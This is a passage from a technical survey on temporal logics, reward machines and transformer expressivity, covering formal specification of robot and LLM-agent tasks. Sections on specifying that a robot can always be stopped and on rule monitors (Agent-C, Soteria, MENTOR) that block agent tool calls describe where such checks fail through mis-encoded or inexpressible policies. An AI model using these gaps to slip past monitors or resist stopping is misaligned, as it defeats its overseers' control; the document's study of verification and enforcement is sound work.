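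No finite automaton can check this task. Suppose an automaton with k states could. Among the k + 1 words that consist of 0, 1, 2, …, k takings, two must lead to the same state, one with i takings and one with j, where i is smaller than j. From that state, i returns must lead to acceptance, because i takings followed by i returns is a correct run. But then the automaton also accepts j takings followed by i returns, which leaves j − i tools missing.

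The task is therefore not a regular language, and LDLf cannot express it. Adding hidden propositions doesn't help, because a fixed number of them has only finitely many combinations of values.

### A cap on the number of tools out at once

If the robot may have at most c tools at once, an automaton needs one state for each count from 0 to c and a "failed" state for runs that leave this range. LTL can express this capped task if repeating a word never moves the automaton around a cycle of two or more states.

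For any word, let d be the number of takings minus the number of returns. Each reading of the word that doesn't fail changes the count by d, so m readings change it by md. If the count is then back where it started, md is 0, so d is 0. This means that even one reading leaves the count unchanged, so the cycle has only one state. The "failed" state cannot be part of a longer cycle, because the automaton never leaves it. The task is therefore star-free for every c.

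This argument fails for parity because one press changes the count by 1, but two presses change it by 2, which is 0 modulo 2. Without the modulus, repeating a nonzero change never gives a total change of zero.

For c = 1, takings and returns have to alternate, which a short LTLf formula can express with the weak "next" and the weak "until":

`(¬return W take) ∧ G(take → X(¬take U return)) ∧ G(return → WX(¬return W take))`

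The cap doesn't limit how many times the robot can borrow a tool during a run, so there are infinitely many correct runs. But the formula has to grow with the cap. A run of c takings followed by c returns is correct, while c + 1 takings followed by c returns is not. The temporal operators must therefore nest at least c deep, by the theorem on repeated blocks.

If the store has ten tools and the trace records each one separately, a designer can also write one formula per tool, such as `G(takeHammer → F returnHammer)`. These ten formulas are enough because the robot cannot take the same tool twice without returning it in between. This works only because the number of tools is fixed.

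### Reward machines with counters

*Counting Reward Automata* (Bester, Rosman and colleagues, 2023) adds counters to reward machines, which makes it possible to specify the task without a cap. Each counter holds a non-negative whole number. At each event the machine can add or subtract a constant, and its next move can depend on whether the counter is zero, but not on its exact value. The tool task needs one working state and one counter. The counter goes up when the robot takes a tool and down when it returns one. The robot fails if it returns a tool when the counter is zero, and it gets its reward if the counter is zero at the end.

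The agent learns on combinations of the world's state, the machine's state and the counter's value. Bester and colleagues limit the length of runs, which also limits the counter and keeps the number of combinations finite. Under this limit, an ordinary reward machine could do the same job with one state for each count, so the counter makes the machine smaller but doesn't make new tasks possible. In one of their tasks, a robot collects a random amount of mail, makes one coffee for each item and delivers everything. The counting machine has three non-terminal states however much mail there is, while the ordinary reward machine grows with the maximum amount.

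Finite-state machines can count visits to a state up to a threshold or modulo a number, but they fail when the count has no limit and its exact value matters. Bester and colleagues' further claim that finite-state methods cannot solve any problem that involves counting visits to a state is therefore too strong.

### Stacks

A machine with two counters can simulate any computer program, but the simulation can be very slow. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) uses a single stack instead. The machine can add symbols to the top of the stack and remove the top one, but it cannot look further down. This makes it more powerful than a machine with one counter and less powerful than a machine with two.

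Their main example is a maze in which the robot must find a treasure and retrace its path to the exit. On the way in, the machine puts each move on the stack. On the way back, each move must be the opposite of the one on top of the stack, which the machine then removes.

With four directions and paths of up to ten moves, there are 1,398,101 possible stacks. If the agent's policy depends on the whole stack, the agent has to learn a case for each one. If the policy depends only on the top symbol, there are five cases, including the empty stack. That is enough in the maze, because the top symbol determines the next move back.

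Varricchione and colleagues compared stack agents with counter agents in three mazes. Some of the counter agents used "counterfactual" learning, which, after each real step, also updates the values for all the other states and counts the machine could have been in. The table shows which agents learned the task.

| Agent | 5 × 5 | 10 × 10 | 20 × 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack, sees the top symbol | yes | yes | yes |
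| Stack, sees everything | yes | no | no |
| Counters, ordinary Q-learning | yes | no | no |
| Counters, counterfactual learning | no | no | no |

The maze is hard for the counter machine because it has to store the path as a number in base 4 and build that number by adding small constants. The work per step therefore grows exponentially, and the runs had a time limit. On a task from the work on counters, in which the agent has to visit one letter as often as another, the counterfactual counter agent and the agent that saw the top of the stack did about equally well. Varricchione and colleagues recommend choosing between the two machines case by case.

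Seeing only the top symbol can also reduce the agent's reward. In another experiment, the stack started with one to five paint stains, and the agent had to request exactly as many units of soap. Only the agent that saw all five positions learned the best policy.

In a continuous world with moving balls, the agent had to touch eight numbered balls and then work through a list of their parities in reverse order. Parity here is a fixed label on each ball, so the task doesn't involve counting modulo 2. On the larger of two maps, the agent with the stack machine learned the task, while agents without it failed, including one whose neural network had its own memory. The list never has more than eight entries, so a finite-state machine could also have stored it, though it would have needed hundreds of states.

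### Rules with variables

Monitoring languages offer a third kind of memory. Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language*, compute rewards from rules that can store values in variables. With `a` for a taking and `b` for a return, their rules for "some number of `a`s, then equally many `b`s" are:

`Main = A<1>`

`A<n> = a (A<n+1> ∨ B<n−1>)`

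`B<n> = if (n > 0) b B<n−1> else b`

On the word `aabb`, the monitor starts with A<1>, reads `a` and continues with A<2>. It reads the second `a` and continues with B<1>. B<1> requires one `b` and then B<0>, which requires the last `b`.

In the experiment by Donnelly and colleagues, an agent on a grid reads a number N at the letter A and then has to visit B, C and finally D, which it must visit N times. They tested every N from 1 to 10, with 20 training runs each. The agent with the rules learned the task for all ten values. Agents with counting machines failed above 3, but only because the number events defined for those machines stopped at 3. For values up to 3, the counting agent with counterfactual learning was faster than the agent with the rules, and the one with ordinary Q-learning was slower.

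Since N was at most 10, LTLf could express the tested task with one case for each value of N. The experiment therefore shows how convenient the rules are, but provides little evidence about tasks that need unlimited memory. If the stored values have no limit, the agent has infinitely many states to learn about, and the usual convergence guarantees for Q-learning no longer apply.

Donnelly and colleagues also compare specifications for a task in which the right ending depends on whether A occurred at least M times. A counting machine can handle this task for every M with one counter and a fixed number of states. It adds M − 1 to the counter at the first A and subtracts 1 at each later A until the counter reaches zero. After the first A, the counter is zero exactly when A has occurred at least M times. This contradicts their conclusion that the machine needs more states or counters as M grows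 because it can only test for zero.

### An option that nobody has to use

A system can meet the requirement "it must always remain possible to stop the robot" even if no one ever stops the robot. Compare two systems. While the first is running, it can continue or stop, and once stopped it stays stopped. The second can only continue running. Only the first system meets the requirement.

Suppose an LTL formula expressed the requirement. It would be true of the first system, so every run of that system would satisfy it. One of those runs continues forever and is also the second system's only run. The formula would therefore be true of the second system too, even though that system breaks the requirement. Mike Gordon gives this argument in his Cambridge lecture slides and credits it to a textbook by Huth and Ryan.

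The proof relies only on the fact that a system satisfies an LTL formula when all its runs do. It therefore also shows that conditions on single runs cannot express a permanent option, even if they use regular expressions, counters or stacks. Removing runs from a system can never make it violate such a condition, but it can remove an option.

Formulas that look similar express other things. `F stopped` requires the robot to stop at some point. `G(request → F stopped)` requires it to stop eventually after every request. The second formula may be what the designer wants, but a system that prevents anyone from making a request also satisfies it.

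Branching-time logic can express the requirement. Its formulas are about the states of a system and the different ways the system can continue from each of them. In computation tree logic (CTL), which Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson introduced in 1981, every temporal operator comes with a quantifier: A for "on all continuations" or E for "on at least one". The formula is:

`AG EF stopped`

From every state the system can reach, at least one continuation leads to `stopped`. *Formal Specification* (Tripakis, 2019) gives similar examples, such as "it is possible to recover from any fault", which becomes `AG(fault → EF recovered)`.

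The formula doesn't specify who chooses the continuation. It is true of a robot that could stop itself but never does, even if its operator cannot stop it. To require that the operator can stop the robot, the specification must also distinguish the operator's choices from the robot's.

CTL cannot express some LTL properties, such as `FG inA`, which requires the robot to stay in room A from some point on. CTL* includes both logics but still cannot express Wolper's even-step condition. If a system has only one run, "all continuations" and "at least one continuation" mean the same thing, so we can delete the quantifiers from any CTL* formula and get an LTL formula with the same truth value. Each of Wolper's traces is the only run of some system, so his proof also applies to CTL*.

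### Rewarding what is possible

In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024), Skalse and Abate call tasks of this kind "modal" because they depend on what the agent could have done. Their example is "you should always be able to return to the start state". They define a modal reward as one that may depend on the environment's transition function as well as the state and action.

If the designer knows the environment, an ordinary Markovian reward can replace the modal one. The designer identifies in advance the states from which the robot can no longer stop and penalizes entering them. But Skalse and Abate prove that no single ordinary reward works in every environment, unless the modal reward doesn't really depend on the environment.

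For example, suppose a robot enters room A or room B and stays there, and each room has a stop switch. In one building both switches work. In another, the switch in room B is dead, but the robot cannot see this. The task penalises entering a room where the robot cannot stop. The policies "enter A and never touch the switch" and "enter B and never touch the switch" should therefore tie in the first building, and the policy for room A should win in the second. But since neither policy uses a switch, each produces the same run in both buildings and gets the same return. Reward machines and all other scores that depend only on the run have the same problem.

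How serious this is depends on how much the designer knows about the environment. Skalse and Abate argue that listing the safe states by hand defeats the purpose of reinforcement learning, which should work in unknown environments. For a robot in a mapped building, though, a program could compute the list. The designer could also add a proposition `canStop` to the trace and require `G canStop`, but then the labelling function has to determine whether the agent can stop.

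Skalse and Abate also sketch a way to learn such tasks. The agent learns one set of values for its main task and another for a side task, such as reaching the stopped state. The reward for the main task shrinks towards zero wherever the side task looks impossible. The agent has to explore the side task often enough to learn its values. They did not implement the method, and they note that it arguably doesn't cover "never enter a state where you would be unable to receive a feedback signal", which only makes sense if someone else is there to send the signal.

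A related difficulty arises when we care what an agent would do if someone asked it to stop. If two policies differ only in how they respond to that request, and the request never comes, their runs are identical. Subramani and colleagues prove that even very general ways of ranking policies by their runs must treat such policies as equal. Only a formalism that scores or ranks policies directly can prefer one of them.

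### When a requirement compares runs

Suppose a machine holds a secret bit and has a light that outsiders can see. What they see must not depend on the secret. One system's only run has the secret 0 and the light off, and another's only run has the secret 1 and the light on. In each system the light can do only one thing, so it reveals nothing new to an outsider who knows the system. But in a combined system that can produce either run, the light reveals the secret, because it is on exactly when the secret is 1.

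If an LTL formula is true of both small systems, it is true of both runs and therefore of the combined system, so no LTL formula expresses the requirement. As with stopping, the proof works for any condition on single runs, however much memory is needed to check that condition.

A condition on single runs corresponds to a set of correct traces. Secrecy instead requires a set of sets of traces, where each inner set is a combination of runs that a system may have. *A Temporal Logic for Hyperproperties* (2013) credits Clarkson and Schneider with naming such requirements "hyperproperties".

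Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2014), in *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*, introduce HyperLTL to express them. A HyperLTL formula starts with quantifiers over the system's traces, and each proposition has a label that shows which trace it refers to. For the light, the formula is:

`∀π ∀π′ G(light_π ↔ light_π′)`

At every step, the light must be the same in any two runs π and π′. If outsiders also provide inputs, the formula should compare only runs in which those inputs agree. Clarkson and colleagues call this version observational determinism.

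It is stricter than secrecy requires, because it also forbids a light that comes on at random, whatever the secret is. Another policy, noninference, can allow such a light. It requires that for every run there is one that looks the same to outsiders but in which a dummy value replaces the secret. With 0 as the dummy value, this is:

`∀π ∃π′ (G ¬secret_π′ ∧ G(light_π ↔ light_π′))`

The table applies both policies to systems in which the secret and the light stay the same throughout each run.

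| Runs of the system (secret, light) | Observational determinism | Noninference |
|---|---|---|
| (0, off) | yes | yes |
| (1, on) | yes | no |
| (0, off), (1, on) | no | no |
| (0, off), (0, on), (1, off), (1, on) | no | yes |
| (0, off), (1, off), (1, on) | no | no |

Neither policy implies the other. The second system satisfies only observational determinism, because it has no run with the dummy value, and the fourth satisfies only noninference. The last system is the fourth one without the run (0, on). Removing that run breaks noninference, because an observer who sees the light on then knows that the secret is 1. A programmer can therefore break noninference by settling a choice that the specification left open. Removing runs cannot break observational determinism, because it cannot create a difference between the runs that remain. Noninference also ignores probabilities. The fourth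 system satisfies it even if the light is nearly always on when the secret is 1 and nearly always off when the secret is 0.

Some programs have to reveal part of a secret. A password checker, for example, shows whether the password was right. Clarkson and colleagues allow this by comparing only runs that agree on whether the password was right. They can also limit how much a program reveals. For a deterministic program with a uniformly random secret, a limit of one bit means that among any three runs with the same public inputs, at least two look the same.

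CTL* also has quantifiers over runs, but it cannot express these policies. In a CTL* formula that begins "for all runs, for all runs", the second quantifier replaces the run that the first one picked, so the rest of the formula can refer only to the second run.

An engineer can check observational determinism with ordinary tools by running two copies of the system side by side. Each step of the combined trace records both lights, so an LTL formula can compare them. Clarkson and colleagues doubt that this method can handle policies such as noninference, which combine "for all" with "there is". Such policies are also harder to check in general, and each further alternation between the two quantifiers can exponentially increase the computation required. Their prototype checked systems of up to ten states in about ten seconds, but it could not yet handle systems with as many as a thousand.

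HyperLTL can even express the even-step condition, if the formula may use a proposition `c` that the system leaves free to take any value at any step:

`∀π ∃π′ (c_π′ ∧ G(c_π′ ↔ X ¬c_π′) ∧ G(c_π′ → p_π))`

The second trace serves only as a clock bit.

But HyperLTL cannot express that it always remains possible to stop the robot. Take the system that can continue or stop at every step, and add a second running state with the same labels as the first, from which the robot can never stop. The system can enter this state at any time while it is running. This adds no new traces, because the original system could already run forever. A HyperLTL formula depends only on the set of traces, so it has the same value on both systems, although only the original meets the requirement. Clarkson and colleagues' second logic, HyperCTL*, allows quantifiers inside temporal operators and can express both kinds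 of requirement. The condition on stopping becomes `∀π G ∃π′ F stopped_π′`, where π′ ranges over the runs that branch off from π at the current step.

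## Rules for language-model agents that call tools

A language model can work as an agent by calling tools, which are functions for tasks such as opening an order, booking a flight or deleting a file. The model writes a tool's name and arguments, and a program runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input. Companies give such agents written policies, such as a requirement to identify a customer before opening an order. If each tool call is one step, most of these policies are conditions on single finite traces. Three recent systems turn them into formal rules and block any call that would break one.

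### From a policy to a check

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, present a system called Agent-C. Slightly shortened, its rule about opening orders is:

`before(get_order_details(order_id=o), True, f:find_user_id_by_email(email=.*), state(order_belongs_to(o)) == output(f))`

Before the agent opens an order, it must have looked up a customer by email, and the lookup must have returned the order's owner. `True` means the rule applies to every order, and `state` reads a value from the shop's database. The language's other predicates are `After`, `Seq` (one call and later another), `Forall` and `Exists`.

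Agent-C translates these rules into first-order logic over the steps of the run. When the model proposes a call, the solver Z3 checks whether the run can continue with that call and still satisfy all the rules. If it can't, the model has to generate a different call.

Soteria, by He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, also uses first-order logic. The symbol ≺ means "happens before":

`∀c: cancel. ∃c′: check_no_flown. c′ ≺ c ∧ c′.reservation = c.reservation ∧ c′.result = true`

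Soteria applies rules such as "the agent may cancel a reservation only after checking that the customer has not yet flown any part of it." First, the model writes a plan, a graph whose edges are tool calls, and the program verifier Dafny tries to prove that every path through it satisfies the rules. During the run, a monitor applies the same rules to each proposed call, given the calls made so far. If the monitor blocks a call, the agent can see from the plan what else it can do.

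Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, write their rules in LTLf. A policy for business trips becomes, among other formulas:

`¬(bookTrain ∨ bookFlight) W checkDistance`

`G(under500km → G ¬bookFlight)`

`F(trainBooked ∨ flightBooked)`

The agent must check the distance before booking, must not book a flight under 500 km, and must complete a booking before it finishes. Each route has its own copy of the formulas, so checking the distance from Toronto to Chicago does not permit a booking from Toronto to Montreal.

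MENTOR compiles the formulas into a finite game in which the agent chooses calls and the environment determines their results. Each position stores the formulas that the rest of the run must satisfy. MENTOR marks a call as unsafe if it breaks a rule immediately or makes a later violation unavoidable, and as progressing if it helps meet an unmet obligation. It can therefore suggest calls as well as block them. Z3 separately checks conditions on a call's arguments, such as who may fly business class.

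### Keeping the rules as written

All three teams tested their systems on customer-service tasks for an online shop. The table compares agents with and without enforcement. The measures differ, so only numbers in the same row are comparable.

| System | Agent and number of tasks | Measure | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-C | Qwen3-32B, 115 | task done, no rule broken | 25.5% | 53.3% |
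| Agent-C | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 115 | task done, no rule broken | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Soteria | GPT-5.4-mini, 114 | task done, no rule broken | 20.2% | 35.1% |
| Soteria | Claude Opus 4.6, 114 | task done, no rule broken | 46.5% | 90.4% |
| MENTOR | GPT-5.4 mini, 57 | success in all five runs | 21% | 40% |
| MENTOR | Claude Haiku 4.5, 57 | success in all five runs | 23% | 26% |

Enforcement improved every result in the table, but the advantage over simpler monitors is less certain. On airline tasks with Qwen3-32B, the rule-based monitor AgentSpec had a slightly higher success rate than Agent-C (38.7% against 35.8%). He and colleagues repeated their airline test five times with GPT-5.4-mini, allowing three planning retries instead of eight. Soteria averaged 50.8% success and AgentSpec 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals.

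Agents under Agent-C and Soteria broke no rule in any reported test. This largely follows from the design, since a call that would break a rule never runs. The result shows only that the agents obeyed the formulas, which may differ from the policy. He et al. corrected some wrongly encoded rules and added missing ones while auditing their results, but at least one mismatch remains in their printed list. The airline's policy sets compensation at $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight and $50 for a delayed one. The formula requires the amount to be one or the other, and a separate rule requires the agent to have found a cancelled or delayed flight. An agent that pays $100 per passenger for a delay satisfies both.

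Anand and colleagues found a similar gap in the scoring program of SOP-Bench, a benchmark they had planned to use in their main results. The program ignores the arguments of tool calls. In a patient-registration task, it counted runs as successful even when the agent registered data that differed from what it had looked up. This happened in 68% of the "successful" runs by an unshielded Qwen3 agent.

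### "Every third transfer is reviewed"

Suppose a bank's policy for its payment agent contains the sentence "every third transfer is reviewed". It has at least three readings:

- **Spacing rule:** the agent never makes three transfers in a row without a review.
- **Exact rule:** the bank reviews the third, sixth and ninth transfers and so on, and no others.
- **Minimum rule:** the bank reviews at least the third, sixth and ninth transfers and so on, and may review others.

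R is a transfer the bank has reviewed, and U is one it has not. The table shows how the rules apply to four runs of six transfers each.

| Run | Spacing | Exact | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| UURUUR | yes | yes | yes |
| RRRRRR | yes | no | yes |
| URUURU | yes | no | no |
| UUURUR | no | no | no |

The exact rule is the strictest and the spacing rule is the weakest. A run that satisfies the minimum rule also satisfies the spacing rule, because one of any three consecutive transfers has a number divisible by three.

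An automaton for any of the three rules needs the states 0, 1 and 2 and a "failed" state that it never leaves. It starts in state 0 and accepts in every state except "failed". For the spacing rule, the state is the number of transfers since the last review. For the other two, it is the number of transfers so far modulo 3.

| Rule | After U | After R |
|---|---|---|
| Spacing | 0 → 1, 1 → 2, 2 → failed | 0 → 0, 1 → 0, 2 → 0 |
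| Exact | 0 → 1, 1 → 2, 2 → failed | 0 → failed, 1 → failed, 2 → 0 |
| Minimum | 0 → 1, 1 → 2, 2 → failed | 0 → 1, 1 → 2, 2 → 0 |

The machines differ only in how they handle a reviewed transfer. LTL can express a rule if no repeated word moves its automaton around a cycle of two or more states.

Under the spacing rule, a review always resets the state to 0. After a word that contains an R, the automaton is therefore either in "failed" or in the state given by the number of Us after the last R. Repeating the word leads to that same state or to "failed", so there is no cycle. A word made only of Us moves the automaton forward until it fails. On a trace that contains only transfers, the formula is:

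`G ¬(¬rev ∧ X ¬rev ∧ XX ¬rev)`

The same argument works for the exact rule. It does involve counting modulo 3, but a review can occur only at the end of a round of three, so the reviews themselves mark the place in the cycle. Let φ stand for `¬rev ∧ WX(¬rev ∧ WX rev)`, where WX is the weak "next". The rule is then:

`φ ∧ G(rev → WX φ)`

If the agent may make other calls between transfers, "the next transfer, if there is one, satisfies φ" becomes `WX(¬transfer W (transfer ∧ φ))`. The spacing formula needs a similar change.

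Under the minimum rule, a review moves the count forward instead of resetting it. Repeating R takes the automaton from state 0 to 1 to 2 and back to 0. State 0 allows two more unreviewed transfers in a row, state 1 allows one and state 2 allows none, so no two of these states can be merged. The automaton therefore has a forbidden cycle, and no LTL formula expresses the rule. The rule is Wolper's condition on every m-th step, with m = 3 and the numbering shifted.

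### Where the count can go

MENTOR's temporal formulas cannot express the minimum rule, but its propositions can do some counting. The definition of a proposition may refer to the number of earlier calls of some kind. Anand and colleagues list addition, subtraction, multiplication and division for these definitions but no remainder operation, although they leave some helper functions out of the list. In one of their benchmarks an agent may make at most 40 calls, so a designer could define `third` as a transfer for which

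`count(transfer) ∈ [2, 5, 8, …, 38]`

and write the rule as `G(third → rev)`. The printed grammar also does not seem to forbid a definition that counts its own earlier cases:

`count(transfer) == 3 × count(third) + 2`

At the third transfer, there have been two earlier transfers and no earlier `third`, so both sides are 2. At the sixth, both sides are 5. Such a definition works for runs of any length, if the software accepts it.

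Rules in Soteria's language can compare the order of calls and the data in them. This is enough to express the spacing rule, which requires a reviewed transfer between the first and last of any three unreviewed ones. It is not enough for the minimum rule, because the transfers may all carry the same data, and first-order logic then cannot distinguish a long row of transfers from a row with one more. The verifier could check more than the notation can express, because it already stores the calls in numbered lists and Dafny can compute remainders.

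None of Soteria's 98 published rules involves counting calls. The closest rules set limits within a single call, such as at most three gift cards per booking. Linear temporal logic's lack of modular counting therefore seems to matter little for airline bookings, shop orders and file handling. It could matter more for a policy on auditing payments.

Agent-C's predicates for the order of calls are much weaker than LTL. Each relates only two calls, and none can require that something does or does not happen between them. If the only data are the review marks, the predicates therefore cannot distinguish the run UURUURUUR from UURUUURUUR, although the second breaks even the spacing rule. Kamath and colleagues recommend a pattern for three calls in a fixed order that has the same limitation. For "check, then approve, then pay", it requires a check before an approval, an approval before a payment,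 and a check before a payment. The run "approve, check, pay, approve" satisfies all three conditions, although no approval comes between the check and the payment.

But Agent-C can read a count from outside the trace. If the bank's developers provide a function that returns the number of transfers from an account modulo 3, the minimum rule becomes:

`before(transfer(id=x, account=a), state(transfers_mod_3(a)) == 2, review(id=y), x == y)`

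The function acts as a memory bit. LDLf could express the rule without one, but in either case someone first has to notice that the sentence requires counting.

### Translating English into formulas

Translation is difficult even for people who know the logic. As evidence, Anand and colleagues cite *Little Tricky Logic*, a 2023 study of misconceptions about LTL by Ben Greenman and colleagues, and a 2019 controlled experiment on how well people understand temporal specifications.

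Language models now do much of this work. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the Agent-C rules for the online shop. With those rules, a Qwen3-8B agent completed 42.1% of the tasks without breaking a rule, the same share as with handwritten rules, although the generated rules contained additional checks. The test covered only one policy and one agent.

MENTOR's rules come from a loop of three model agents. One translates the policy into rules, another writes test traces and labels them as allowed or forbidden, and a third settles disagreements. The choice of model for this loop can matter a great deal. In the Operations domain, a Qwen3 agent completed 64% of tasks in all three runs with rules by Claude Opus 5, but only 34% with rules by a Claude Sonnet model. In the shop domain, the Sonnet rules did slightly better, with 46% against 39% for the Opus rules.

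*NeuroSTAR* compares the meanings of several translations of an English sentence. Two language models, each at two settings for randomness, write four candidate formulas. NeuroSTAR turns these into automata and finds traces that some accept and others reject. A language model judges which of these traces fit the sentence, and the models that wrote the formulas use those judgments to revise them.

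On four cleaned benchmarks, between 75.8% and 94.1% of the final formulas were equivalent to the reference formula. Many of the errors came from ambiguous English. "First go to A, then go to B and stay there" may or may not forbid an earlier visit to B, and the benchmark's reference formula allows one. With 60 such sentences removed from two benchmarks, accuracy on those two rose to 96.4% and 100%. A single model with five worked examples reached 93.4% and 97.4%.

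Real regulations are harder for the program than benchmark sentences. It was tested on 108 sections of Virginia's driving law, which average 273 words, compared with 9 in the benchmark closest to practice. The four initial candidates all had the same meaning for only 25% of the laws, compared with 86.7% of the benchmark sentences.

### When no formula exists

Any LTL formula that a translator returns for the minimum rule will be wrong on some run, even if the rule is given in unambiguous English. Two obvious candidates are the formulas for the spacing rule, which is weaker, and the exact rule, which is stronger. The spacing rule would let the agent make every third transfer without a review, as long as the bank reviewed the second, fifth, eighth and so on. Under the exact rule, the monitor would block a cautious agent that asked for a review of every transfer. Both formulas are well formed,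 and nothing in either one shows that it replaces a different rule.

Testing the formula on examples does not solve the problem. For any finite set of traces labelled "allowed" or "forbidden", some LTLf formula classifies them all correctly, since it can list the allowed ones. MENTOR's loop stops when the formula agrees with the test traces, so it can succeed even if no LTLf formula expresses the policy. In *NeuroSTAR*'s benchmark tests, the judges saw traces of at most five steps. On runs of up to five transfers, the minimum rule requires only a review of the third, which `WX WX rev` expresses. The judges would have no reason to reject that formula, although it ignores the sixth transfer. If all four candidates have the same meaning, the program stops without consulting the judges.

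The published scores do not measure this risk. Every sentence in the four benchmarks has a reference formula, so none of them tests what a translator does when no formula exists. The driving laws had no reference formulas, so human raters checked whether one of the shortest traces forbidden by each final formula really broke the law. It did for 89 of 106 laws. This test can catch a formula that is too strict but not one that is only too weak. If a translator replaced the minimum rule with the spacing rule, the shortest forbidden trace would be UUU, which breaks both rules, so the raters would miss the error. If it chose the exact rule, the shortest would be a single R, and the raters would see that the policy allows it.

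A translator could avoid silent substitutions by first producing an automaton or an LDLf formula, since one exists for every regular requirement. It could then test whether the smallest automaton is counter-free. For the minimum rule, the test would find the cycle caused by repeated reviews, and the translator could report to the user that LTL needs an extra proposition for the count.

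## Transformers as recognisers of temporal tasks

Agent-C, Soteria and MENTOR check tool calls with ordinary programs, which can keep any count a programmer adds. A company could instead show the record of calls to a language model and ask whether the agent followed the policy. The agent also has to keep track of the policy while it works. Most language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. A simplified transformer can recognise exactly the tasks that LTL can express.

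### Attention and the star-free languages

A transformer turns each step of a trace into a vector, a list of numbers, and revises these vectors in a series of layers. Each layer uses an operation called attention, which computes a score for every pair of positions. The scores determine how much information passes from one position to another. A small network then processes the vector at each position separately. Masking restricts which positions can pass on information. Under strict future masking, a position receives information only from earlier positions. To use the transformer as a recogniser, we read a yes or no from the vector at the last position.

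Yang, Chiang and Angluin (2023), in *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages*, prove the result in the title under four assumptions:

- Attention is hard, so each position receives information only from the position with the highest score. If several positions tie, a fixed rule picks the earliest or the latest. Real transformers use soft attention, a weighted average over many positions.
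- The network gets no information about step numbers, so order matters only through masking. Most real transformers encode positions.
- Masking is strict. Standard transformers also let a position attend to itself. With that kind of masking, the network recognises only star-free tasks for which it makes no difference how often a step is immediately repeated. It can then check that visits to two rooms alternate, but not that the robot switches rooms at every step.
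- The network answers at once, without writing anything first.

### From formulas to networks and back

The proof uses an intermediate programming language, B-RASP. A B-RASP program computes rows of truth values, one for each step of the trace. It starts with one row per letter, which is true wherever that letter occurs. A Boolean operation combines existing rows step by step. An attention operation finds, for each step, the latest earlier step at which a condition S is true, and copies the value of a condition V from there. If no such step exists, it uses a default value D. Other attention operations pick the earliest such step or search later steps.

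If we evaluate formulas at the last step, "since" is the only temporal operator we need in LTL. In its strict version, `φ since ψ` is true if ψ held at some earlier step and φ has held at every step in between. One attention operation can compute this by finding the latest earlier step at which ψ is true or φ is false, and copying the value of ψ there. If ψ is true at that step, φ has held at every step since, so the formula is true. If ψ is false, either φ failed after ψ last held or ψ never held, so the formula is false. The table shows this for `inA since press`.

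| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | `inA`, `press` | `inA` | `inA` | `inB` | `inA` | `inA` |
| Step that attention selects | none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| `inA since press` | false | true | true | true | false | false |

In the other direction, an attention operation becomes the formula

`(¬S since (S ∧ V)) ∨ (¬(true since S) ∧ D)`

The first part covers the case where S has held before and V was true the last time it did. The second covers the case where S has never held.

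A B-RASP program can be translated into a transformer that stores each row in its own entry of the vectors. Attention layers carry out the attention operations, and the small networks carry out the Boolean ones. The reverse translation works because hard attention produces only finitely many different vectors. If k different vectors can occur before a layer, at most k(k + 1) can occur after it, because each new vector depends on the previous vector at the same step and on the vector attended to, if any. With an alphabet of two letters, at most 6 vectors can occur after one layer and 42 after two, however long the trace is. A fixed number of truth values can therefore record which vector occurs at each step.

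We can also see directly why such a network cannot check for an even number of presses. Suppose it uses future masking and the robot presses the button at every step, so all positions start with the same vector. After one layer, only the first position can differ from the rest, because nothing comes before it. Each further layer can distinguish at most one more position. A network with k layers therefore gives the same answer on all such runs longer than k, just as an LTL formula does on runs longer than its nesting depth.

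Adding layers always lets the network recognise more tasks. For example, a rule might forbid an agent from making three unreviewed transfers in a row, even with any number of other calls in between. Yang, Chiang and Angluin's depth theorem implies that such a network needs three attention layers to check this rule.

### Soft attention with limited precision

Real computers store each number with a fixed number of bits. In *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models*, Li and Cotterell (2025) combine this limit with soft attention, keeping strict masking and leaving out position information. Such transformers recognise exactly the tasks that LTL can express with "at some earlier step" as its only temporal operator. Equivalently, these are the tasks recognised by an automaton that never returns to a state after leaving it.

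This excludes much more than parity. The automaton for `(AB)*` alternates between the states "A next" and "B next", so the task is excluded. The task "the run ends in room B" is also excluded, because the robot may enter and leave that room any number of times.

*Unique Hard Attention* traces the difference to how attention breaks ties. A hard-attention head that gives every earlier step the same score reads the previous step if ties go to the latest, and the first step of the trace if ties go to the earliest. Transformers that always break ties in favour of the earliest step recognise the same tasks as Li and Cotterell's. They cannot find the most recent "write" instruction, so they cannot simulate a memory bit that later instructions may overwrite.

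Some architectures restrict certain attention heads to the last few steps. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Local Attention in Transformers* (2026) finds that a window of one step adds the most expressive power, because it identifies the previous step exactly.

### Counting steps and counting presses

Positional encodings can let a transformer recognise conditions on even-numbered steps. If the encoding repeats every m steps, the network can compute the step number modulo m. In logic, this corresponds to adding modular predicates, such as "this step's number is even", which serve the same purpose as a clock bit.

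Yang, Chiang and Angluin's hard-attention transformers, when given periodic position information of this kind, recognise exactly the regular languages in the circuit class AC0. A task is in AC0 if, for each input length, a circuit of "and", "or" and "not" gates decides it, where the number of layers is the same for all lengths and the number of gates grows at most polynomially with the length. Each gate may have any number of inputs.

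Because each circuit handles only one input length, its designer knows in advance which inputs belong to even steps. A single "and" gate over those inputs checks Wolper's sensor condition. The input length also determines whether the run has an even number of steps, so the circuit can check this without using the inputs. But the designer doesn't know at which steps the robot will press the button. In 1984 Merrick Furst, James Saxe and Michael Sipser proved that AC0 circuits cannot determine whether the number of presses is even.

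The proof relies on the fact that one false input makes an "and" gate false and one true input makes an "or" gate true. Fixing some of the inputs can make the output of an AC0 circuit constant while many inputs remain free, but the parity of the presses is undetermined until every input is fixed.

Sensitivity, the number of steps at which changing the value would change the answer, measures the same difference. On runs of ten steps, parity has a sensitivity of 10, because changing any step changes the answer. The sensor condition has an average sensitivity of about 0.31, because most runs violate it at several steps and no single change would make them satisfy it.

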